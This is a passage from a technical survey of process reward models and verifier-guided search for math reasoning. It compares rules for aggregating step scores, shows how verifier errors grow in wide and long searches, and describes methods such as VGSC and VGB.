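The paper's own verifier, BayesianPRM, improves both. It has 20 small scoring layers on top of one language model. Another network estimates which layers will best predict the rollout counts for the current prefix and gives them more weight. The system then multiplies each layer's weight by e^(−score/0.05), which favours low scores. If two layers start with equal weight and predict 0.90 and 0.70, the combined score is 0.704 instead of their average, 0.80.

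BayesianPRM had an average ECE of 0.186 and reached 56.5% in best-of-16, 1.5 points more than the ordinary PRM. When every method had rollouts from the test generator, its ECE was 0.126, well below the quantile method's 0.187, but its lead in best-of-16 was only 0.7 points. The preference for low scores would also increase the error of a verifier whose scores were already too low.

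## Combining step scores into one score for a solution

The aggregation rule turns a solution's step scores into one number and can determine which solution ranks first. Even perfectly calibrated step scores give a misleading combined score if the rule doesn't suit what they measure.

### Five rules

For a solution with T steps that score p₁ to p_T, the common rules are:

- the product, p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T
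- the geometric mean, which is the product raised to the power 1/T
- the minimum, which is the lowest step score
- the mean, (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T)/T
- the last score, p_T

The table applies them to three solutions of the same problem.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum | Mean | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
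| B | 0.97, 0.97, 0.80, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.99, 0.60, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The product and the minimum choose A, the two kinds of mean choose B, and the last score chooses C.

### When multiplying is correct

The product comes from the chain rule of probability. For a solution with three steps, the rule states that

Pr(all correct) = Pr(step 1 correct) · Pr(step 2 correct | step 1 correct) · Pr(step 3 correct | steps 1 and 2 correct).

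Suppose a verifier scores the three steps of the bakery solution, giving 0.98 to "4 × 12 = 48 rolls", 0.97 to "48 − 30 = 18 rolls left" and 0.99 to "18 ÷ 6 = 3 bags". The probability that the whole solution is sound is then 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94.

This holds even if the errors aren't independent, but each score must be the probability that the step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. Human labels that stop at the first mistake suit this condition, because the PRM then trains only on steps that follow correct ones.

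The condition fails if the verifier estimates whether the whole prefix is correct, which is how *The Weakest Link Tells It All* defines correctness. The ideal scores for the same solution would then be 0.98, 0.95 and 0.94. The last score is already the probability that the whole solution is correct. Multiplying all three gives 0.88, which is too low because it counts the doubt about the first step three times.

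The minimum is also an upper limit on the chance that every step is correct, if each score is the chance that its step is correct whether or not the others are. That chance equals the minimum only if the other steps never fail when the lowest-scoring step is correct, for example because a single misreading of the question makes them all wrong.

### Why continuation values don't multiply

Suppose the continuation values after the three steps of a solution are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Their product is 0.38, although the estimated chance of success after the last step is 0.9. The value of 0.6 included the risk that the second and third steps would go badly. They went well, so the estimate rose, but multiplying by 0.6 still counts that risk.

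Ratios of continuation values can be multiplied. If the generator solves the question from scratch half the time, the three steps change its chances by factors of 0.6/0.5, 0.7/0.6 and 0.9/0.7. The intermediate values cancel, leaving 0.9/0.5. Since 0.5 is the same for every solution to the question, the product ranks solutions in the same order as the last score.

### The effect of length

A solution with ten steps that each score 0.95 has a product of 0.60, while one with twenty steps that each score 0.97 has a product of 0.54. The product therefore ranks the shorter solution higher, but the geometric mean ranks the longer one higher, at 0.97 against 0.95. If each score is an accurate probability that its step is correct, the shorter solution should rank higher, because twenty small risks add up to more than ten slightly larger ones. The geometric mean measures how reliable a typical step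 is, not the chance that the whole solution is correct.

Multiplying step scores unfairly penalizes solutions with more steps when a verifier never gives a full 1. If it scores obviously correct steps at 0.99, a solution with twenty of them gets 0.82 and one with five gets 0.95, although both are certainly correct. Dividing the same text into more steps also lowers its score.

The product and the geometric mean give the same ranking for solutions with the same number of steps. In ordinary beam search, all the unfinished prefixes in a round have the same number of steps, so the search prunes the same ones under either rule. The choice matters for finished solutions of different lengths.

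Averaging step scores can reward padding. Steps that score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.77. Adding three restatements of the question, each scoring 0.99, raises the mean to 0.88 and the geometric mean from 0.74 to 0.86, although the doubtful step is still there. The product falls slightly, from 0.405 to 0.393, and the minimum stays at 0.5.

Length affects the minimum too, because each extra step gives the verifier another chance to underrate a correct step. If the verifier gives a very low score to 2% of correct steps, 18% of correct ten-step solutions and 33% of correct twenty-step solutions will contain at least one such score.

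### How small errors compound

Suppose a solution has twenty steps, and each is correct with probability 0.95 given that the earlier ones are. The whole solution is then correct with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. If the verifier scores every step at 0.97, the product of the scores is about 0.54. The error of 0.02 per step makes the product about 1.5 times too high, while the geometric mean is only 0.02 too high.

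This can change which solution ranks first. A five-step solution whose steps the verifier correctly scores at 0.85 is sound with probability 0.44. It is better than the twenty-step solution but ranks below it, because the twenty-step solution has an inflated score of 0.54.

Errors in both directions do less harm because they partly cancel. If each of the twenty scores were 0.02 too high or too low at random, the product would typically be off by about 10%, compared with 52% when all of them are too high. Consistent bias is therefore the main danger for the product, and Park and colleagues found that PRM scores were consistently too high compared with success rates.

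### Why studies disagree about the best rule

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on human labels and scored a solution by the product of its step scores. Snell and colleagues compared the product, the minimum and the last step score for a PRM trained on labels from rollouts, and the last score did best. They suspected that their result differed from earlier work because of the labels. Their PRM also beat a separately trained ORM, even though using only the last score made the PRM work like an ORM. The step labels may therefore have helped mainly during training.

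The clearest test of this explanation comes from Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, who trained verifiers on the easier problems in MATH and tested them on problems of all levels. They tried seven aggregation rules with three kinds of training labels:

- With human step labels, the last score did poorly.
- With the same human labels plus final-answer labels on whole solutions, it did much better.
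- With Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, it also did much better.

The first two verifiers were trained on the same human labels, so the added final-answer labels probably caused the improvement. A PRM trained only on human labels scores the last step on whether that step is correct, which it can be even when an earlier mistake makes the answer wrong. Final-answer labels train the verifier to score the whole solution at its end. The verifier trained only on step labels classified 80.4% of steps correctly but only 63.5% of final outcomes. Adding final-answer labels raised outcome accuracy to 74.4% and left step accuracy almost unchanged at 79.8%.

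Sun and colleagues also report that Lightman and colleagues found the product and the minimum about equally good. In their own tests, the minimum worked well in best-of-N and the product in weighted voting. One problem was to find the length of a hallway that a robot crosses in 90 seconds if it covers a kilometre in 2.5 hours. The generator gave the wrong answer, 36 metres, 139 times and the right one, 10 metres, 99 times. When each solution's vote was weighted by the product of its step scores, the wrong solutions had a total of 11.3 and the right ones 23.7. One wrong solution with several doubtful steps had a product of 0.00007, so it added almost nothing to the total.

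Studies that use rollout labels don't always favour the last score, partly because many never test it. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and compared the product, minimum, mean and maximum. The maximum did poorly, as one would expect, since one good step can't make up for a mistake elsewhere. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but they used the minimum, reasoning that one error invalidates a proof.

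The verifier BiPRM reads each solution twice, once forwards and once with the steps in reverse order, and combines the two scores for each step. This breaks the condition for multiplying step scores, because the score of step 2 also depends on steps 3 and 4. If step 4 looks wrong, it can lower the scores of several earlier steps, and multiplying them then penalises the solution repeatedly for the same problem.

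SCAN, a method by Ding and colleagues for cleaning rollout labels, produces labels that fall between the two meanings, because each label is the success rate after a step divided by the success rate from the question alone. If the generator solves the question half the time, and its success rates after the three steps are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the labels are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Only the second step lowered the success rate, from 0.5 to 0.25. The minimum and the last score both give 0.5, but the product gives 0.25 because it counts that loss twice, in the labels of the second and third steps. For a verifier that predicted these labels perfectly, the minimum or the last score would therefore be a better choice than the product.

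The choice between the product and the minimum may not matter much for a PRM that judges step correctness. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three rules, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the verifier and a 1.5-billion-parameter math model as the generator. The table shows average percent accuracy on five benchmarks: MATH, olympiad problems, science questions, common-sense questions and logic puzzles about truth-telling knights and lying knaves.

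| Method | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote, 25 solutions | 59.4 | 61.1 | 56.9 |
| Beam search, top solution | 46.0 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| Beam search, majority vote | 57.0 | 57.4 | 56.6 |

The minimum's lead over the product in the weighted vote comes entirely from the 100 logic puzzles, where the minimum reached 65.3% and the product 56.2%. On the other four benchmarks, the minimum averaged 60.1% and the product 60.2%.

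In the weighted vote, the mean did worse than the product, by 3.0 points on MATH and 4.3 on the olympiad problems. This is probably because one bad step barely lowers an average. If nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the mean is 0.86 and the product is 0.03. With the mean, a faulty solution therefore keeps most of its weight, and the result is close to ordinary majority voting.

### What happens when a step is missing

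When step scores are multiplied, a solution can score higher by leaving out a step. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Deleting the third step raises the product by 43%, from 0.45 to 0.65, even if the solution needs that step. The geometric mean rises by only 5%, from 0.82 to 0.87. If the other scores stay the same, deleting a step raises the product whenever that step scored below 1. It raises the geometric mean only if the step scored below the solution's geometric mean, and the minimum only if the step alone had the lowest score.

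In practice the other scores don't stay the same, because the verifier reads the shortened solution again and may notice the gap. The change in the logarithm of the product is

−ln(score of deleted step) + sum of the changes in ln(score) of the remaining steps.

The first term is a bonus for being shorter. The second term is negative if the verifier lowers the scores of steps that no longer follow from what comes before.

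StrictPRMBench measures how often the deletion changes the search's choice:

1. A 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B-Preview, writes 32 solutions to each question from GSM8K or MATH500, and the verifier scores their steps.
2. The test copies a high-scoring solution and deletes one step that the reasoning needs, leaving the final answer unchanged.
3. The shortened copy replaces one of the other solutions in the set, and the verifier scores it.
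4. Each aggregation rule selects a solution from the original set and from the altered one. The test counts how often the two selections differ.

Seven verifiers and two benchmarks give 14 combinations. The table shows how often the selection changed, in percent.

| Verifier | Product, GSM8K | Geometric mean, GSM8K | Product, MATH500 | Geometric mean, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 32.6 | 5.8 | 31.2 | 13.3 |
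| InternLM2, 7B | 15.6 | 6.5 | 20.2 | 9.8 |
| Skywork, 1.5B | 22.0 | 11.6 | 21.0 | 8.9 |
| Skywork, 7B | 24.1 | 9.6 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 10.2 | 3.9 | 19.4 | 11.1 |
| RLHFlow, 8B | 4.4 | 2.8 | 12.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 4.0 | 3.2 | 8.2 | 6.9 |

On average, the selection changed 9.6 percentage points more often with the product than with the geometric mean. It changed more often with the product in all 14 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. Some changes may have happened because the copy replaced the solution that a rule had originally selected. Zheng repeated the analysis without those cases, which kept 96% of the data. The gap was then 9.9 points, and every change was a switch to the shortened copy.

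The average is weak evidence about verifiers whose scores are suited to multiplying. The two InternLM2 models are general reward models that score each prefix as if it were a complete response, and Math-Shepherd was trained on rollouts, so the chain rule doesn't justify multiplying their scores. The Qwen PRM's developers do use the product, and with that verifier the differences were 0.7 and 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

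The verifiers' scores also reflected many of the missing steps. In a separate test, Zheng compared deleting necessary steps with deleting redundant ones. Deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting a redundant one for all seven verifiers on both benchmarks, by 9 to 41 percentage points. The two kinds of deletion came from different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

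Selections changed even less often with the minimum and the last score, whose rates were 10.1 and 12.7 points below the product's. But stability alone doesn't make a rule good, since a rule that always returned the first solution would never be affected by a deletion elsewhere.

On the original solutions, the choice of rule hardly affected how often the Qwen PRM selected a correct answer. On GSM8K, both the product and the geometric mean selected a correct answer for 447 of 500 questions. On MATH500, the product did so for 372 and the geometric mean for 369, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet the two rules selected different solutions for 121 GSM8K questions and 216 MATH500 questions. For most of these questions, both solutions reached the right answer.

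Answer accuracy can't show which of two solutions with the same answer is better reasoned, so the study also used human judgements. Annotators compared solutions in 200 cases where the two rules selected different ones after a deletion. Most annotators preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 cases and the product's choice in one, and most had no preference in 84. All of these cases came from InternLM2 and Skywork verifiers. On solutions without deletions, most annotators had no preference in 374 of 420 cases. The product's weakness therefore matters most when solutions leave out needed steps, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often generators leave them out on their own.

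### Using both kinds of score to choose the next step

A search can combine step correctness and continuation value, as long as each covers a different part of the solution. Fadeeva and colleagues derive such a combination for a search called Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency (VGSC).

They start from the solutions that an ideal search would return. Let P be the probability that the generator writes a given solution, and V the verifier's probability that all its steps are correct. The search should return each solution with a probability proportional to

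P(solution) · V(solution)^α,

where α sets how strongly the verifier influences the result. With α = 0, the search samples from the generator alone. With α = 1 and a calibrated verifier, P · V is the probability that the generator writes this solution and that it is correct. By Bayes' rule, the search then samples solutions as the generator would if it wrote only correct ones.

To turn this into a rule for one step, the derivation adds up the formula over every possible ending. The chain rule splits both P and V into a part for the steps so far, a part for the next step and a part for the ending. The first part is the same for every candidate step, so it drops out. The probability of choosing a step is then proportional to

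P(step) · V(step)^α · Q,

where Q is the average of V(ending)^α over the endings the generator might write. The rule has one factor for how likely the generator is to propose the step, one for whether the step is correct and one for how well the solution is likely to go from there. The continuation values of earlier prefixes don't appear, so this rule doesn't repeat the mistake of multiplying 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9.

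Calculating Q exactly would require many rollouts for every candidate step. VGSC instead uses a second PRM, which starts as a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Fine-tuning changes only its last four layers and teaches it to predict the share of ten rollouts that reach the right answer.

This adds two approximations. First, the predicted value already falls when the new step is wrong, so the search counts some errors twice, once in V and once in the predicted value. Second, VGSC also raises the predicted value to the power α. If the prediction is accurate and α is above 1, the exact Q lies between the predicted value and that value raised to the power α, but VGSC always uses the lower end. With α = 10, a predicted value of 0.8 becomes 0.11, while the exact Q could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.8.

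### How the search applies the rule

VGSC writes each solution as follows:

1. The generator proposes one next step.
2. The search accepts it with probability w = (V · predicted value)^α. If it rejects the step, the generator proposes another.
3. If the search rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, with chances proportional to w/(1 − w).
4. The search adds the chosen step to the solution and repeats the procedure until the solution is complete.

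It writes five solutions this way and returns the most common answer. It can reject a proposed step, but it never goes back to an earlier step.

The method doesn't need to calculate the generator's probability P, because the generator already proposes likely steps more often. The formula in step 3 corrects for all five proposals having been rejected. Rejected steps appear in proportion to P · (1 − w), and multiplying by w/(1 − w) gives the intended proportion, P · w.

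The table applies this to the four openings of the bakery problem from the first section, assuming that the generator proposes each equally often.

| Opening step | V × continuation value | Share of choices, α = 1 | Share of choices, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48 rolls | 0.78 | 42% | 77% |
| The 30 sold rolls would have filled 5 bags | 0.57 | 31% | 16% |
| There are 4 trays with 12 rolls each | 0.50 | 27% | 8% |
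| 4 + 12 = 16 rolls | 0.001 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

The restatement ranks third here, despite its high step-correctness score. Unlike beam search, VGSC still chooses it sometimes, which keeps the five solutions varied and limits the damage when the scores are wrong.

A larger α makes the search reject more proposals. In this example, it rejects all five 4% of the time with α = 1 and 60% of the time with α = 5. In the experiments, it rejected all of them at 46% of steps on average with α = 1 and at 67% with α = 10. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that accepted steps follow the intended probabilities exactly if the weights are exact, but with α = 10, two-thirds of the steps came from the approximate choice in step 3. That share was 20% on MATH and 81% on the olympiad problems.

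### Accuracy and cost

Fadeeva and colleagues compared VGSC with other methods on the same five benchmarks, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter generator. The voting methods used 25 solutions, while beam search and VGSC used five solutions with up to five proposals for each step. The last two columns show the average number of tokens written and the estimated compute per MATH problem.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on MATH | Tokens | Trillion operations |
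|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.2% | 76.5% | 14,778 | 45 |
| Weighted vote | 59.4% | 80.5% | 14,791 | 253 |
| Beam search by step correctness | 46.0% | 77.4% | 19,837 | 339 |
| Beam search by continuation value | 58.7% | 80.1% | 12,337 | 211 |
| Beam search by continuation value, majority vote | 60.7% | 79.0% | 12,639 | 217 |
| VGSC, α = 1 | 59.5% | 80.1% | 10,138 | 195 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 63.1% | 81.1% | 15,179 | 290 |

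With α = 10, VGSC was 2.4 points more accurate on average than the best other method but used about a third more compute. On MATH, its lead over the weighted vote was 0.6 points. The gains were larger on science questions (70.3% versus 67.0%) and common-sense questions (54.5% versus 49.8%), which are outside the verifier's training. The result doesn't depend on the exact value of α, since values of 5 and 20 gave averages of 61.9% and 62.5%.

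The compute figures for VGSC are based on its two PRMs sharing the 24 layers they have in common. In the experiments, the PRMs ran as separate models, which would bring the total to about 470 trillion operations. Even the lower figure is enough compute to generate about 160 solutions without a verifier, so the table doesn't show how VGSC compares with majority voting at equal compute. Fadeeva and colleagues plotted accuracy against compute on 300 questions from three of the benchmarks. VGSC was among the best methods at nearly all budgets, but the voting methods used at most 64 solutions.

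The advantage varied with the generator and the verifier:

- With a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator, VGSC reached 63.3%, compared with 61.1% for the best other method, but used more than twice as much compute.
- With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma generator, it reached 70.4%, and the weighted vote reached 70.2% with the same compute.
- With ReProbe, the small probe that reads the generator's internal states, VGSC with α = 5 matched the weighted vote at 55.0% and used 29% less compute. Scoring costs almost nothing with this verifier, so writing fewer tokens saves more.

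VGSC can also make a poor verifier do more harm. One science question asks whether the word "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because "pink" falls between them alphabetically. The verifier gave higher scores to solutions that looked for a connection in meaning and answered no. VGSC got the question wrong, although a majority vote without the verifier got it right.

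Fadeeva and colleagues ran the searches with each score alone and with both to find out which score caused the gains. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Search | Step correctness | Continuation value | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, top solution | 46.0 | 58.7 | 53.6 |
| Beam search, majority vote | 57.0 | 60.7 | 60.8 |
| VGSC, α = 5 | 61.0 | 57.5 | 61.9 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 63.1 |

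VGSC did best when it used both scores, but this was at most 0.9 points better than using the better single score. With α = 10, step correctness alone beat every beam search in the table, so most of VGSC's advantage over beam search seems to come from accepting steps at random and voting on the results.

In beam search without a vote, adding step correctness to the continuation value lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, probably because easy steps that make no progress get near-perfect step-correctness scores. In one olympiad problem, each term of a sequence is twice the previous one plus 1, and the task is to find how many numbers built from its terms can be prime. Beam search by step correctness kept adding lines that calculated further terms, nearly all of which scored 1.000. By the eleventh step, the solution had reached the 21st term but contained nothing about which numbers were prime. Taking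 the product of the step scores doesn't penalize such lines, because multiplying by 1.000 leaves the product unchanged. With the Llama generator, beam search by step correctness wrote 42,567 tokens per problem, compared with 15,646 for beam search by continuation value.

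## How verifier errors grow in wider and longer searches

The same verifier can do more harm in a large search than in a small one. A wider search compares more candidates at each choice, so an overrated one is more likely to rank first. A longer search makes more choices in a row, and one early mistake can affect every later choice.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose 16 candidates all have a true value of 0.50, and the verifier's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. Each score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the search keeps the highest score, which averages 0.68 because it belongs to the candidate with the largest upward error.

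*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate as s · m, where s is the standard deviation of the errors and m is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the item most. If one of ten bidders knows the exact value, that bidder wins only when the other nine all underestimate it, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

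When candidates differ in quality, the highest-scoring one is usually better than average but also overrated. A verifier can remove this bias by moving each score towards the average in proportion to the share of score variance that is noise. If the average is 0.50 and half of the variance is noise, a score of 0.70 should become 0.60. This correction affects stopping rules and thresholds but doesn't change which candidate ranks first.

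### A limit on the number of candidates

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) use this effect to derive a limit on how many candidates a search should compare at once. They assume that exactly one of n candidates is correct and the others are equally bad. They model each score as the candidate's quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s.

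Let d be the gap in quality between the correct candidate and the wrong ones. The correct candidate is a single draw, so its score is right on average. The best of the n − 1 wrong candidates gains about s · √(2 ln(n − 1)) from being the luckiest of its group. The correct candidate therefore stays ahead on average only if

d > s · √(2 ln(n − 1)).

Solving for n gives the limit

n = 1 + exp(d² / 2s²).

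In their beam search, a beam of width k tries k continuations of each of its k prefixes, so n is k².

| Ratio d/s | Largest useful number of candidates | Largest useful beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3 | 1 |
| 2 | about 8 | 2 |
| 3 | about 91 | 9 |
| 4 | about 3,000 | 54 |

Halving the noise doubles the ratio from 2 to 4 and raises the limit from 8 candidates to about 3,000, so a better verifier can support a far wider search.

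Dalal and colleagues describe the limit as conservative. A beam search keeps several candidates, so it loses the correct one only if several wrong ones score higher, and real pools often contain more than one correct candidate. The square-root formula also overestimates the advantage from luck, giving 3.0s for 90 wrong candidates when the true average is about 2.5s.

Under their assumptions, a search beyond the limit can still do better than no search, although they expect it to do worse. The limit is the number of candidates at which the best wrong one scores as high as the correct one on average. With a ratio of 1, the limit is about 3 candidates, but among 16 candidates the correct one still has the highest score 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick.

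### Two scorers at widths 1 to 4

Dalal and colleagues tested their theory on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects that include mathematics, medicine and logic. They used three generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters and beam widths from 1 to 4, so each selection had at most 16 candidates. They scored candidates with either the Math-Shepherd PRM or *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text, which each generator computed for its own solutions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

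| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 2 | PRM, width 3 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

With the PRM, the widest beam was 3.4 to 8.9 points more accurate than a single sample. With perplexity, widening the beam didn't help any of the generators. Accuracy fell for Llama and Mistral, but by less than twice their combined standard errors, so the evidence that perplexity does harm is weaker than the evidence that it fails to help.

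The experiment doesn't test the formula. Dalal and colleagues did not measure d or s, which they call "not directly observable". Instead, they inferred from the results that the PRM's limit is at least 16 candidates and that perplexity's is about 2. Almost any result would fit some ratio of d to s. The formula also predicts a decline for PRMs, which would have to occur beyond width 4. Dalal and colleagues tested no wider beams because a single run on one subject at width 4 already took about a week on an A100 GPU.

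They also examined individual selections on biology questions, with Mistral as the generator and perplexity as the scorer. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1. In one case, a wrong path scored 0.009 better than the correct one. They recommend checking these margins, or comparing widths 1 and 2 on a few questions with known answers, before running a wider search.

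### When more candidates lower accuracy

A larger pool usually contains both more correct and more wrong candidates. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) therefore assume that a fixed share of solutions is correct, and compare the highest score among correct solutions with the highest among wrong ones.

If the scores of correct and wrong solutions are normally distributed with the same spread, and correct solutions score higher on average, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches 100% as N grows. Accuracy rises much more slowly than the chance that the pool contains a correct solution. It eventually falls only if the wrong solutions' scores are more spread out. In that case, a small pool favours correct solutions because their average is higher, but a large pool favours wrong ones because their scores are more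 extreme.

Yano and colleagues estimate where the second effect overtakes the first. If the correct scores have average μ₁ and standard deviation s₁, and the wrong ones μ₂ and s₂, the two highest scores are about equal when

μ₁ + s₁ · √(2 ln N) = μ₂ + s₂ · √(2 ln N),

which gives

N = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2(s₂ − s₁)²).

Suppose the averages differ by 1 and s₁ is 1. The turning point is about 270,000 solutions if s₂ is 1.2, 260 if it is 1.3 and 7 if it is 1.5. Small differences in spread can therefore determine whether a search reaches the decline.

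The researchers used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Correct solutions scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong solutions often varied more. In some settings, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N increased. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar fall after about 400 samples.

Measuring the two spreads directly would require knowing which solutions are correct, so Yano and colleagues estimate them. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treat the one with the higher average as the correct group. The search stops once it has drawn at least 32 samples, the lower-scoring group is more spread out, and the pool has passed the estimated turning point. With the reward model whose accuracy declined most often, this rule saved samples and raised accuracy in the cases where more sampling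 did harm, but it didn't raise accuracy where more samples still helped. The rule can also fail if the incorrect solutions form the higher-scoring group.

### When a search prunes every valid path

Unlike best-of-N, which keeps all its solutions until the end, beam search discards most of its prefixes along the way. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured the effect of this in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* by comparing beam search with repeated sampling, which writes complete solutions without a verifier. They counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was right. Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions, but beam search used more compute because it wrote eight candidate steps for every prefix it kept.

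The verifiers were a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and an ORM trained to predict from partial solutions whether the final answer would be right. On GSM8K, search with the PRM led repeated sampling by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution. Search was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the ORM at 4 solutions. The next table shows the lead of search over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter math model at each difficulty level of MATH.

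| Verifier and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM, 1 solution | 11.6 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 17.7 | 7.0 |
| ORM, 32 solutions | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM, 1 solution | 8.5 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 2.5 |
| PRM, 32 solutions | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Search generally lost by a wider margin on harder problems, where guidance should be most useful. With the ORM, the margin on level 5 grew to 32.8 points when the generator and verifier were trained only on levels 1 to 4.

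These results apply most directly to tasks with an exact final check, such as formal proofs. If an imperfect verifier had to choose the final answer, repeated sampling would lose some of its advantage, because the verifier might not pick the one correct solution among 32.

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined beam searches in which the ORM selected 8 of 64 candidates to keep. They ran 4 rollouts from every candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and called a candidate valid if any rollout reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the verifier had at some point discarded every valid candidate. In the rest, the generator had at some point produced no valid candidates.

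Like the hard labels described earlier, this test counts a prefix as valid even if it rarely succeeds or contains a repaired error. A verifier that ranks such a prefix low therefore isn't necessarily wrong.

More direct evidence comes from searches that generated more candidates but still kept 8. Their results didn't improve and were sometimes worse. At the first selection, larger pools contained a valid candidate for more problems, but the rate at which the verifier kept one barely rose, levelled off or fell. This is expected from the overestimation effect when wrong candidates greatly outnumber valid ones, and failures were indeed most common where few candidates were valid.

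Yu and colleagues tried two remedies and measured how much more often a selection kept at least one valid path:

- **Random selection weighted by score.** The search turns scores into probabilities and draws the survivors from them. The gain was 1.6 to 2.0 points on GSM8K and 2.8 to 6.1 on MATH. It was as high as 11.8 when the models had not trained on problems of the tested level.
- **One rollout per candidate.** The generator completes each candidate once, and the same verifier scores the finished solution. Using this score alone gained 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH. Averaging it with the original score lowered the result on MATH by 0.8 points.

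The largest gain on MATH came when scores hardly affected which candidates were kept. If the ORM's scores lie between 0 and 1, the best candidate was at most about 11% more likely to survive than the worst. Choosing 8 candidates almost at random therefore kept a valid path more often than taking the verifier's top 8. One reason may be that the top 8 often resemble one another, so one misjudgement can remove every alternative.

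Besides keeping one valid path, a search should avoid spending compute on hopeless prefixes, and random pruning would keep many of them. Yu and colleagues did not run complete searches with either remedy, so the effect on final results is unknown.

### How errors accumulate over many steps

Longer solutions require more rounds of selection. If each round has a 2% chance of discarding every valid prefix, a 50-round search loses them all 64% of the time.

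Small errors can also accumulate in searches that choose steps at random. With exact continuation values, a search can pick each next step with a probability proportional to

P(step) · value after the step,

where P is the generator's probability of writing that step. It then produces solutions exactly as the generator would if it wrote only correct ones. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show how this breaks down when the values are slightly wrong.

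In their first example, the generator writes texts from the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, each equally likely, and a text is correct if it contains no *c*. The search should therefore write *a* and *b* equally often. If the verifier overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10% but is otherwise exact, the search writes *a* 52.4% of the time. A text of 100 letters then has about 52 *a*'s instead of 50, which is hard to notice. A text of 10,000 letters has about 5,240 instead of 5,000, and a correct search would almost never deviate that far by chance. In general, the distance from the right distribution grows with the relative error times the square root of the length.

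All of these texts are still correct, because the verifier gives zero to any prefix that contains a c. The errors change only which correct texts the search finds. That matters for a task such as writing varied test cases, but not for one that needs a single right answer.

The second example does affect quality. The generator writes strings of zeros and ones, and strings with more ones are better. With exact values, the search would write 73% ones. If the verifier's scores lag one step behind, each prefix gets the score that the previous prefix should have received. The score is then the same whether the next digit is 0 or 1, so the search writes only 50% ones. A verifier whose score drops for "48 − 30 = 28" only after the following line has the same weakness, because a search that cannot backtrack has already accepted the step.

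### A search that moves back as well as forward

The late score in the second example still contains useful information, because it shows whether the previous step was a good one. Rohatgi and colleagues use it in an algorithm called VGB, short for value-guided sampling with backtracking. VGB holds one prefix at a time and can either add a step or delete the last one:

1. Each possible next step gets the weight P(step) · score after the step.
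2. Deleting the last step gets a weight equal to the current prefix's score.
3. The algorithm picks one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.
4. It repeats this until it has made a set number of moves.

Suppose the verifier mistakenly gave "48 − 30 = 28 rolls left" a score of 0.40. The generator has two possible next steps, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The verifier now detects the error and scores them 0.10 and 0.05. Multiplying probability by score gives them weights of 0.06 and 0.02. The weight for going back is 0.40, so VGB deletes the faulty step with probability 0.40/0.48, or about 83%.

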